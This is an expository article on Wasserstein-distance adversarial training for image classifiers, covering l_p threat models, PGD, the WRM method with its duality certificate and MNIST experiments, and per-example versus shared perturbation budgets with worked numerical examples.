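# Wasserstein adversarial training and whether transport costs describe realistic perturbations

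## Adversarial training, l_p balls and two uses of transport cost

In adversarial training, developers try to make a machine learning model harder to fool by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause errors, paired with the correct answers. The alterations need a limit because a large enough change can turn an image into a picture of something else. Most researchers set that limit with an l_p norm, which measures how much the pixel values have changed. A smaller group uses a transport cost, which assigns a number to moving mass from one place to another, and the Wasserstein distance built from it. They do so partly in the hope that transport costs describe the changes that occur in real use better than l_p norms do. Whether they do depends on what the transport moves and which real changes one has in mind.

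### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, labels the photograph correctly but gives a different label to a second photograph that looks identical to people.

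The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made a network output that label. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large brought it to zero.

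A claim that a model resists such inputs means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Norms and transport costs both limit capabilities, so "threat model" here means the stated set of changes an adversary may make.

### l_p balls

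An l_p ball contains all inputs within a fixed l_p-norm distance of the original. This distance is the ball's radius, usually written ε. Attacks in this literature use p = 1, 2 or infinity, according to *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods that prove robustness. The l_2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l_infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. For pixel values between 0 and 1, changing one value by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 under both norms. Changing a hundred values by 0.1 each leaves the l_infinity distance at 0.1 but raises the l_2 distance to 1.

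Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the field's standard radii. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, they are 8/255 in l_infinity and 0.5 in l_2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker can change every one of them by eight of the 255 brightness steps without exceeding the l_infinity limit. The resulting l_2 distance is about 1.7, well outside the l_2 ball. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l_2 ball but exceeds the l_infinity limit.

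The original case for l_infinity, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), started from sensor precision and had little to do with how photographs change in the world. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that size. The paper also explained why tiny changes can have large effects. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε × m × n. This effect grows with n, while the l_infinity distance stays at ε.

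Carlini and colleagues concede that l_p threat models are highly limited and do not match real threats well. They still defend them because the precise definition makes progress measurable, and because a model that fails inside an l_p ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. However, a model that is robust inside the ball may still fail under those threat models, which is a reason to consider other limits on perturbations.

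### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L rises as the model's answer gets worse, S is the set of allowed changes, and E denotes the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack, which looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ to keep the average loss low even under these attacks.

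Neither problem can be solved exactly for a large network. For the inner one, Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step to increase the loss. If a step leaves the allowed set, PGD projects back to the nearest point inside it. For an l_infinity ball, this means clipping each coordinate to its allowed range. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with a radius of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, four steps upward would bring it to 0.54, and clipping returns it to 0.53. The training loop runs this attack on each example and updates θ using the perturbed example.

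Mądry and colleagues reached 46% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of inputs their model still classified correctly under their strongest attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison of 186 models now reaches 75.28% in the l_infinity setting, with 93.6% clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack). But across the 98 models in that setting, clean accuracy is on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

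The set S in the formula need not be defined by a norm. Mądry and colleagues chose the l_infinity ball and called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research. Transport costs are one candidate for such a notion.

### Transport cost and Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport began in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch at the least cost (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024, *Statistical Optimal Transport*). Monge required all the sand at one spot to go to a single destination, so his problem has no solution when the sand at one spot must fill two holes. Leonid Kantorovich removed this restriction in 1942 by allowing sand from one spot to go to several places.

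A plan of this kind is a coupling. For a finite number of heaps and holes it is a table whose entry in row i and column j gives the amount going from heap i to hole j. Each row must add up to what the heap holds, and each column to what the hole needs. The transport cost c(z, z') is the price of moving one unit of mass from one point to the other. Multiply each entry by its price, add everything up, and the result is the total cost of the plan. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

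W_c(P, Q) = the least value, over all couplings of P and Q, of the average of c(z, z')

Suppose half the earth lies at 0 metres and half at 3 metres, and the holes are at 1 and 4 metres, each with room for half. The transport cost is the fraction of earth moved times the distance it moves. Moving each heap to the hole one metre to its right has a total cost of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Moving the heap at 0 to 4 and the heap at 3 to 1 has a total cost of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. No plan has a lower cost than the first, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.

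The price is a choice, and the distance inherits its character. With squared distance as the price, the good plan still costs 1 while the crossing plan costs 10, because squaring punishes long journeys. A flat price of 1 for any move at all would ignore geography: carrying earth a millimetre would cost as much as carrying it a kilometre. (Textbooks usually define a p-Wasserstein distance, which prices a move at distance to the power p and takes a p-th root at the end. That p has nothing to do with the p in l_p.)

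### Moving examples or moving brightness

Two papers brought this machinery into adversarial training, and they apply it to different objects.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) treat the dataset as the pile of earth. Each point z is a whole example, an image together with its label, and in a dataset of 1,000 images each carries a thousandth of the mass. In this dataset-level transport, the adversary changes the distribution of the data by moving examples to new places in the space of possible images. The cost of a move is typically a squared l_p norm of the difference between the old example and the new one. With the l_2 norm, moving one image out of 1,000 by a distance of 2 costs 4/1,000. Sinha and colleagues make the cost of changing a label infinite so that the adversary cannot relabel images. In principle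 the adversary may choose any distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the original, but in practice they penalize transport instead of fixing a cap in advance.

Ordinary adversarial training is a special case of this framework. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a transport cost that is zero for any move within ε and infinite for any move beyond it, which recovers the usual ball around each example. The framework also applies beyond photographs. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which calls the Wasserstein approach widely used, tests its methods on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

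*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses pixel-level transport, which treats a single image as a distribution of brightness over pixel positions, rescaled to total 1. The cost of moving a unit of brightness from one pixel to another is the distance between them on the pixel grid, so moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel has a cost of 0.1. Each image gets its own Wasserstein ball, which replaces the l_p ball in the PGD loop, although projecting onto it takes much more computation than clipping.

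Wong and colleagues call the earlier work by Sinha and colleagues relevant but orthogonal, because it perturbs the data distribution while their own method perturbs each example. The two methods have little in common beyond the word "Wasserstein". In dataset-level transport, an l_p norm usually still measures how far each image moves. Only pixel-level transport replaces that norm as the way to compare two images.

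### An image with six pixels

Wong and colleagues illustrate the Wasserstein distance with a six-pixel image. Shifting its content one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, because the brightness moves only one pixel, but a large change in l_infinity, because pixel values flip from one extreme to the other. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in l_infinity but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move halfway across the image.

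A row of three bright pixels followed by three dark ones, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), puts numbers on this.

| Change | New row | l_infinity distance | Squared l_2 distance | Pixel-level transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Greying by 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 1.2 |

The shift moves all the brightness by one pixel on average, at a cost of 1. The greying moves 40% of it by three pixels, at a cost of 1.2. This order depends on the strength of the greying. If it moved 10% of the brightness, it would cost 0.3 and be the smaller change on every measure. The order also depends on the width of the image. In a row of 32 pixels with the left half bright, greying moves brightness 16 pixels, so it costs more than a one-pixel shift if it moves more than 1/16 of the brightness.

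Sinha and colleagues typically use a cost like the one in the squared l_2 column for moving an example, and it ranks the two changes in the same order as l_infinity. There is therefore no special reason to expect a model trained with dataset-level transport to tolerate shifted images. To treat shifts as small changes, one has to choose a per-example cost that is low for them.

### What "realistic" could mean

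One meaning of "realistic" is that a perturbation resembles ordinary image changes, such as those caused by the camera moving or the object turning. Wong and colleagues appeal to this sense when they write that their distance naturally covers scaling, rotation, translation and distortion. Goodfellow and colleagues had made no such claim for adversarial training, which they contrasted with the usual practice of adding shifted copies of images to the training set. Developers expect shifts to appear in the test data, whereas adversarial training uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model. For a transport cost to be realistic in this sense, its ball should contain the ordinary changes at a radius small enough to exclude the strange ones.

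"Realistic" can also refer to shifts between datasets. A tumour detector may move to a hospital with a different scanner, where the whole collection of images differs from the one the developers used, even though no individual image has been altered. Sinha and colleagues give this concern as their first motive. Before discussing attacks, they mention changes in the underlying domain and covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. The relevant evidence for this kind of realism is performance on a second, independently collected dataset, not visual inspection of altered images.

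A perturbation can also be realistic in the sense that it resembles what attackers do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

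Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what constrains such people. In their strictest setting, the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no human could detect. A looser setting requires only that the content be preserved. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily because viewers will tolerate the cropping to see the fight. In the loosest settings, the attacker can supply any input, perhaps on condition that it looks genuine or carries some payload. These settings have no original image to measure from, so neither an l_p norm nor a pixel-level transport cost can describe the limit on the attacker.

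## Training with a transport penalty: the method of Sinha and colleagues

An adversary who may rearrange a whole dataset has infinitely many distributions to choose from, too many to search at every training step. Sinha and colleagues avoid this search by penalising transport, which splits the problem into one small problem per training example. Their method, WRM (Wasserstein risk minimisation), runs much like ordinary adversarial training. It also has a convergence proof and a certificate, which is a proved bound on the loss, but the adversary must be weak for the proof to apply and for the certificate to be easy to compute.

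### From a budget to a price

Let P₀ be the distribution of the data and ρ the most the adversary may spend on transport. The developer looks for the parameters θ that do best against the worst distribution within reach:

min over θ of [ max over P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of the average loss under P ]

Other researchers had limited the adversary with a divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. An adversary limited this way can change how much each training image counts but cannot add new images. An attack on a classifier needs new images, and a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that include them.

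The usual cost is a squared distance, which is not a distance because it violates the triangle inequality. Moving from 0 to 2 directly costs 4, while stopping at 1 costs 1 + 1 = 2. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the strict definition of a Wasserstein distance requires the cost to be a norm or a distance, and they drop this requirement to give modellers more freedom. Sinha and colleagues use the name "Wasserstein distance" for all costs. With the squared-distance cost, ρ is in squared units.

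Earlier work had solved the capped problem for a limited class of convex losses, which does not include the loss of a deep network. For deep networks Sinha and colleagues call the problem intractable at an arbitrary ρ. They therefore remove the cap and charge the adversary γ, the penalty parameter, for each unit of transport cost:

max over P of [ average loss under P − γ × W_c(P, P₀) ]

Under a cap, all the examples draw on one budget, and moving one image further leaves less for the rest. Under a price, no example affects any other. Each unit of mass that the adversary sends from z₀ to z earns the loss at z and costs γ × c(z, z₀). The best plan sends every example to the point where the difference is largest, wherever the other examples go. That largest difference is the robust surrogate loss:

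φ_γ(θ; z₀) = max over z of [ loss(θ; z) − γ × c(z, z₀) ]

The penalised worst case over all distributions equals the average of φ_γ over the original data, so we can run a separate search for each example instead of searching over distributions.

The price also gives information about the cap. Take any distribution P that costs at most ρ. The unspent budget, ρ − W_c(P, P₀), is zero or positive, so adding γ times that amount to the average loss cannot lower it. The sum is γρ plus the penalised value of P, which is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ. Every γ therefore yields an upper bound on the capped worst case. The duality result adds that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

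max over P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of the average loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + average of φ_γ ]

This holds even for a neural network, whose loss has many peaks and valleys as the image changes, because the adversary chooses a distribution. A half-and-half mixture of two altered datasets has an average loss exactly halfway between theirs and a transport cost no greater than the average of theirs. The problem is therefore convex in the distribution, however irregular the loss is in the image, and standard duality theorems apply. Blanchet and Murthy had proved a more general version in 2016. Sinha and colleagues give their own proof for convex, continuous costs.

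A one-dimensional example shows how the penalty, the surrogate and the upper bound are related. Let the input be a single number, the loss 3z, the transport cost (z − z₀)² and γ = 2. Moving the input up by s raises the loss by 3s and incurs a penalty of 2s². The difference is largest where 3 − 4s = 0, at a shift of 0.75. This shift has a transport cost of 0.5625 and raises the loss by 2.25. The penalty is 2 × 0.5625 = 1.125, so the surrogate exceeds the original loss by 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125. For a cap of ρ = 0.5625, the upper bound is γρ plus the surrogate, which is 1.125 + 1.125 = 2.25 above the original loss and equals the rise the adversary achieves.

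### Why labels cannot move

If the adversary could change an example's label y as well as its image x, the easiest way to raise the loss would be to leave a picture of a 7 alone and relabel it as a 1, and training on such pairs would teach the model wrong answers. The infinite cost on label changes rules this out:

c((x, y), (x₀, y₀)) = ‖x − x₀‖² if y = y₀, and infinity if y ≠ y₀

The maximisation in φ_γ therefore runs over images only.

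This choice assumes that the original label still fits the altered image. That is safe for small changes, but if the transport penalty is low enough, the adversary can reshape an 8 until people read it as a 3, while the training label is still 8. The infinite cost of changing a label also fixes the proportion of each label in the dataset, so this adversary cannot represent a hospital where tumours are more common than in the training data.

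Infinite costs can also limit where the adversary makes changes. If changes outside a small region of the image have infinite cost, the adversary can alter only that region, like someone putting a sticker on an object.

### The training loop

A training step starts by drawing an example and searching for its worst altered version. The search begins at the original image x₀ and climbs by gradient ascent. For the squared l_2 cost, each move is

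x ← x + step size × [ gradient of the loss at x − 2γ(x − x₀) ]

The first term in the brackets pushes the image towards higher loss, and the second pulls it back towards x₀, more strongly the further it has moved. In the example above, with a step size of 0.1, the shift goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.48 and then 0.588. Each step closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.75. After 15 steps, the number Sinha and colleagues use in their experiments, the gap is below 0.0004.

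The second half of the training step holds the altered image fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it, as in ordinary training. New weights would lead to a different altered image, but this doesn't affect the gradient if there is a single best altered image. That image maximizes the surrogate, so a tiny change to it leaves the surrogate unchanged to first order. The gradient with respect to the weights, computed at the altered image, is therefore the true gradient of the surrogate.

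PGD training has the same two steps but limits perturbations differently. PGD projects each image into a ball of fixed radius, whereas WRM penalizes the distance an image moves, so images whose loss rises steeply move further than others. Sinha and colleagues report that WRM training takes 5 to 10 times as long as training without an adversary, about the same as other adversarial training.

The developer chooses the penalty γ and does not set the budget ρ directly. After training, the average transport cost of the adversary's perturbations is the budget it used under that penalty. Sinha and colleagues call this amount the achieved level of robustness. It depends on the model, so the same γ can correspond to different budgets for different networks.

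### Smooth losses and high penalties

Gradient ascent is guaranteed to find the best altered image only if the surface it climbs has a single peak. A network's loss usually has many peaks, but if the loss is smooth, subtracting a large enough transport penalty leaves only one. The penalty is a multiple of squared distance, which curves upward in every direction, so subtracting enough of it makes the whole surface curve downward.

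A "gently rolling" loss is smooth, meaning that moving the input by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L × d, for some fixed number L. From here on, L is this smoothness constant, not the loss. In one dimension, L is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. The dome is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. A strongly concave function has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size closes a constant share of the gap at every step, as in the 40% example.

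The minimum γ depends on how the cost is scaled. Sinha and colleagues state their condition for a cost that is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least 1 in every direction, as half the squared Euclidean distance does. The loss curves upwards by at most L, and the penalty reduces that curvature by at least γ, so the loss minus the penalty is concave when γ is at least L and strongly concave when γ is greater than L. Their experiments use the full squared distance, which has a curvature of 2, so the penalty subtracts 2γ and any γ above L/2 is enough. The two thresholds describe the same adversary, because halving the cost and doubling γ leaves the penalty unchanged.

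A loss of z² shows what happens near the threshold. Its second derivative is 2, so L = 2, and with the cost (z − z₀)² the threshold for γ is 1. Setting the derivative of z² − γ(z − z₀)² to zero gives the best altered input, z = γz₀/(γ − 1). For an original input of 1:

| γ | Altered input | Transport cost | Loss at altered input | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 1.5625 | 1.25 |
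| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 100 | 121 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 |

At γ = 1 the expression reduces to 2z − 1, which grows without limit, and when γ is below 1 it curves upwards. Pixel values in a real image have a fixed range, so they cannot grow without limit, but they can reach the edge of that range. The surface may also have several peaks, and gradient ascent may then stop on a low one.

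Many networks have no smoothness constant because their units use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and no penalty is large enough to make the penalized loss dome-shaped around such a corner. Building on a result by Katz and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues show that for some ReLU networks it is NP-hard to find the worst input even inside a simple box, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. They instead use the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the corner with a curve.

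The guarantee also requires a transport cost that curves in every direction. The squared l_infinity distance depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so subtracting it adds no curvature in directions that leave that pixel unchanged. The guarantee therefore does not cover the l_infinity norm, which most of the field uses. For that norm, Sinha and colleagues offer a separate search procedure, which they describe as a heuristic.

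Sinha and colleagues prove that the training loop converges when γ is above the threshold. The average squared gradient of the surrogate objective over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the standard rate for ordinary training on non-convex problems. The loop approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer help, which need not be the best model. Stopping the inner search slightly short of its peak adds an error that does not shrink with more training. For a 1-strongly convex cost, this error is proportional to 1/(γ − L), so it grows as γ falls towards L.

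The condition is harder to apply to a real network, because nobody knows its L. Sinha and colleagues derive an upper bound on L, but the bound is so loose that a γ above it may produce little robustness in practice. It is more practical to compute the second derivatives of the loss at each training example and check whether the surrogate curves downwards there, although this only tests the curvature at those points.

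### The certificate

The duality result also lets a developer bound the damage that an adversary can do to a finished model. For every budget ρ and every γ,

worst average loss within ρ ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ over the training examples + error term

The first two terms come from duality. The error term is needed because the developer has n training examples instead of the true distribution. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), where the developer chooses t. A larger t raises this probability but also increases the error term. With t = 3, the probability is at least about 95%.

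The example with loss 3z shows how tight the first two terms are. With γ = 2 and a budget of 0.5625, the certified rise in loss and the true worst rise are both 2.25. For a budget of 1, the best attack shifts every input by 1 and raises the loss by 3, while the certificate gives 2 × 1 + 1.125 = 3.125. For a budget of 0.25, the true worst rise is 1.5 and the certificate gives 1.625. The bound is valid for every budget and exact at 0.5625, the budget the adversary uses when γ = 2.

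A bound on the average loss also limits the error rate. A model that answers wrongly gave the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is at least ln 2 on that example, or about 0.69. If the certified average loss is 0.07, the adversary can cause errors on at most about 10% of examples.

The weak part of the bound is its error term, which grows with the flexibility of the model. For a model with d parameters and n training examples, the term scales with √(d/n). With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4, before the other factors in the formula, while a classifier that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of 2.3. Sinha and colleagues warn that such bounds may be too large for practical use in security-critical applications. Their plots put the certificate close to the worst-case loss on test data,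 but the plotted certificate omits the error term. The plots therefore support the duality part of the bound but do not show that the complete bound is small enough to be useful.

A developer can avoid the error term by applying duality directly to a fixed set of test examples. This bounds how much an adversary could raise the loss on those examples, given their labels, but the bound does not extend to new images.

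Both versions require the true maximum inside φ_γ. If gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed surrogate is too small and the supposed bound may fall below the real worst case. The inequality still holds when γ is low, but we cannot then be sure that we have computed its right-hand side correctly.

### The experiments of 2017

Sinha and colleagues illustrated the effect of smoothness with a toy problem. They drew points in a plane, labelled them by whether they fell inside or outside a circle, and removed the points close to the circle. About 70% of the remaining points were inside, so an adversary gains most by pushing inside points outwards, and a robust boundary should be round and lie further out. WRM with ELU units produced such a boundary. With ReLU units, the boundary also moved outwards but was lopsided. Ordinary training and fast-gradient training, which alters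 each example with a single gradient-based step, also produced uneven boundaries.

The main test used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had three convolutional layers with ELU units and one fully connected layer. Sinha and colleagues trained it with the squared l_2 cost and 15 inner steps. They set γ to 0.04 times the average l_2 length of a training image (9.21), or about 0.37. With this γ, moving an image by an l_2 distance of 1 increases the penalized objective only if it raises the loss by more than 0.37. The surrogate was strongly concave at 98% of the training images. The theory requires strong concavity everywhere, so even this experiment was slightly outside the proven range.

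Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with ordinary training, fast-gradient training, an iterated version of fast-gradient training, and PGD training. The adversarial methods used l_2 balls with a squared radius equal to the average transport cost of WRM's perturbations. All the models reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Each model was then attacked with PGD under both the l_2 and the l_infinity norm. Every adversarially trained model made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and WRM made the fewest, fewer even than the model trained on PGD attacks.

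They also measured how far an adversary would move the test images for a given weight on the transport penalty. The distances differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and were shortest for WRM. A short distance is a good sign, since the adversary stops early when moving an image further would raise the loss only a little. Sinha and colleagues conclude that WRM works by making the loss flatter around each image.

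Flatness could reflect real robustness or only a failure of the attacks, because every attack in these tests followed the gradient. Small gradients can make such an attack fail even if a harmful image lies nearby. Several defences of that period hid their gradients in this way, and later attacks broke them. Strong concavity removes this problem where it holds, because gradient ascent then finds the true maximum, but the experiments establish it only for most of the training points.

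Sinha and colleagues also lowered the price for a single image of an 8 until each model misclassified it. The PGD-trained model answered 0, the model with iterated fast-gradient training answered 2, and the others answered 3. The altered digits that fooled WRM tended to look like the digit the model named, a judgement the authors made by eye. (They ran the method on a simulated pole-balancing task as well, with changed physics in place of altered images.)

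### Larger attacks

WRM's advantage shrank when Sinha and colleagues halved γ to about 0.18 to allow the adversary larger perturbations. The surrogate lost its strong concavity at more than 10% of the training images, and the gaps between WRM and the other l_2-trained models became less clear against larger attacks. In a separate test, they trained models at a range of values of γ and attacked them all with the same adversary. Lowering γ brought diminishing gains in robustness, which fits the theory, because the inner search is unreliable when γ is low.

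Compared with models trained on l_infinity attacks at this larger budget, WRM did better on unaltered images and against small attacks in both norms. It did worse against large attacks, especially l_infinity attacks.

The rival models' better results under large attacks, and perhaps their worse results on clean images, may be partly due to how Sinha and colleagues matched the budgets. They set the l_infinity radius to the average of the largest pixel change that WRM's adversary made in each image. This radius is fairly large because an l_2 adversary tends to concentrate its changes on a few influential pixels. For example, if it spreads a move of l_2 length 1 evenly over 16 pixels, each pixel changes by 0.25. An l_infinity adversary with a radius of 0.25 can change all 784 pixels by that amount, a move of l_2 length 7. The rival models therefore trained against a much stronger adversary.

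Sinha and colleagues write that WRM becomes another heuristic when the adversary has a large budget, and that training certifiably secure models against large perturbations remains an open question. They also doubt that the standard l_infinity defences help much against such perturbations. A large l_infinity attack can make an image unreadable to people, while a large l_1 attack can concentrate on a critical part of the image and leave the rest unchanged. They think progress on large perturbations may require moving beyond l_infinity models.

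### Criticism of the small budgets

The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2018. According to a summary by Packt Hub, a technology news site, the reviewers' scores averaged 9 out of 10. One reviewer said the result applies when a developer does not ask for too much robustness. The reviews also included complaints that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that the paper lacked comparisons with proper baselines. In the abstract they submitted, Sinha and colleagues claim only "moderate levels of robustness" and good results against imperceptible perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, also describes the guarantee as applying to small perturbations.

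Sinha and colleagues do not put a number on "imperceptible", but a comparison with the usual MNIST test gives an idea of the scale. Mądry and colleagues used an l_infinity radius of 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is easy to see. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by an l_2 distance of 8.4, nearly the average length of a digit. At a γ of 0.37, the penalty for such a move would be 26 units of loss, about eleven times the loss of random guessing. An attacker inside that ball can do harm with far smaller changes, but the ball also includes changes much larger than any WRM's adversary would make under its penalty. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best attack known at the time lowered the accuracy of the model by Mądry and colleagues only from about 98% to 88% at that radius, a result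 that a defence strong only against imperceptible changes does not match.

Zhang and colleagues found that the protection can also fail when an attack starts from a slightly altered image. They changed the contrast of MNIST test images slightly or added a faint grey background. People could still read the digits easily, and the models classified them about as accurately as before. They then ran a standard gradient-based attack from these altered images, which they call blind spots, and found adversarial examples with small distortions. The results were very similar for models by Mądry and colleagues, models with a certified defence by Wong and Kolter, and models by Sinha and colleagues.

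Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that developers can optimise robustness only around the training images they have. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average distance their adversary moves the training images approaches its value on the true distribution as the dataset grows. But their theorem assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, and greyer digits do not. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack goes beyond the threat model of adversarial training, where each perturbation starts from an ordinary test image. This is a weaker defence of WRM than of PGD training, because Sinha and colleagues give shifts in the data as a reason for their framework.

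The l_2 cost is a likely reason WRM does not cover these images. Lightening all 784 pixels by 0.05 is barely visible, but it moves the image by an l_2 distance of 1.4, and at a γ of 0.37 the transport penalty subtracts 0.72 from the adversary's objective. The model still classifies the lighter digit correctly, so the change barely raises the loss. During training, gradient ascent from the original digit is therefore unlikely to move in this direction and reach the harmful images that lie beyond the lighter digit.

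## One budget for the dataset or one for each example

WRM's adversary moves some images further than others, while a PGD adversary has the same radius for every image. The difference comes from how a Wasserstein distance combines the moves. If it averages them, the adversary has one budget for the whole dataset and can move one image less in order to move another further. If it takes only the longest move, each image has its own budget, and the Wasserstein ball becomes the usual l_p ball around each example.

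### From the average move to the longest move

The p in a p-Wasserstein distance is its order. Because a move of length d costs d^p and the distance is a p-th root, a budget of ε at a finite order allows any plan with

average of d^p ≤ ε^p

Order 1 limits the average distance, and order 2 limits the average squared distance. Higher orders give long moves more weight. At infinite order, the budget limits the longest move, so no mass may travel further than ε.

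The order and the norm that measures d are separate choices. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say that the order controls flexibility between images and the norm controls flexibility between pixels. An infinite-order ball with the l_infinity norm therefore limits how much any pixel in any image can change.

Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that the infinite-order case is ordinary adversarial training. If labels are fixed, an infinite-order budget of ε lets each example move up to ε from its starting point, regardless of how far the others move. In the worst dataset, each example is therefore at the point in its own l_p ball where the loss is highest. Finding these points is the inner problem of Mądry and colleagues, which PGD solves approximately.

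For a Wasserstein distance of finite order p, an adversary with a shared budget is at least as strong as one with the same budget ε for each example. If every example moves by at most ε, the average of d^p is at most ε^p, so the shared budget allows everything the per-example budget does. It also allows some examples to move further than ε because others do not move.

Staib and Jegelka also observed the convergence in training. They trained networks on MNIST with an l_infinity budget of 0.1 and stored a separate allowance for each training image, initially set to 0.1. The algorithm then redistributed the allowances within each batch. Across runs at orders 2, 3, 4 and 7, the allowances clustered more closely around 0.1 as the order rose.

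The model that Staib and Jegelka trained on iterated per-example attacks made the fewest errors under per-example attacks in both the l_infinity and l_2 norms. It beat WRM and their own shared-budget methods, even though a shared budget makes the adversary stronger. They suggest that their algorithms may not have found the worst distribution, or that the shared-budget models had somewhat higher per-example loss in exchange for robustness to a stronger adversary.

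This ranking conflicts with that of Sinha and colleagues, who found that WRM beat PGD training. Staib and Jegelka tried nine values of the penalty γ and kept the best, 0.001, which is hundreds of times lower than the value in the main experiment of Sinha and colleagues. At that value, WRM probably lacked its convergence guarantee.

### Four examples and a budget of 2

Suppose a dataset has four equally weighted examples, and a model classifies them all correctly. The nearest inputs that the model gets wrong are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from these examples. With a per-example budget of 2, the adversary can reach an error from the first two examples but not from the others, so the error rate is 50%. The first example needs only half its budget, and the adversary can't transfer the rest to another example.

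An order-1 shared budget of 2 allows an average distance of up to 2, or a total of 8 across the four examples. Moving the first three to their nearest errors uses 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The last example is 6 away from its nearest error, so the adversary uses the remaining 2 units to move a third of its mass there and leaves the rest in place. If the whole example moved a third of the way, the model would still classify it correctly. The error rate is 3/4 + 1/12, or about 83%.

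At order 2, the average squared distance can be at most 4, so the total for the four examples can be at most 16. Moving the first three uses 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and moving the last would take 36. The remaining 2 units are enough to move 1/18 of its mass, which makes the error rate about 76%.

| Budget | Error, per-example budget | Error, order-2 shared budget | Error, order-1 shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
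| 1 | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 100% |

Raising the order shrinks the adversary's advantage. With a budget of 2, the error rate falls to about 65% at order 4 and 51% at order 10, close to the 50% error rate under a per-example budget.

The calculation follows the rule for a fractional knapsack, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity and may take part of an item. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, credit this formulation to Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright. Each example's value is its share of the dataset, and the amount of budget it uses is its distance from an error, raised to the power p. The adversary moves the examples nearest to an error first, until the remaining budget can't cover the next one in full, then moves a fraction of that one. No other plan does better, because if a plan moved a distant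 example while leaving a nearer one alone, switching to the nearer one would produce the same error with less of the budget.

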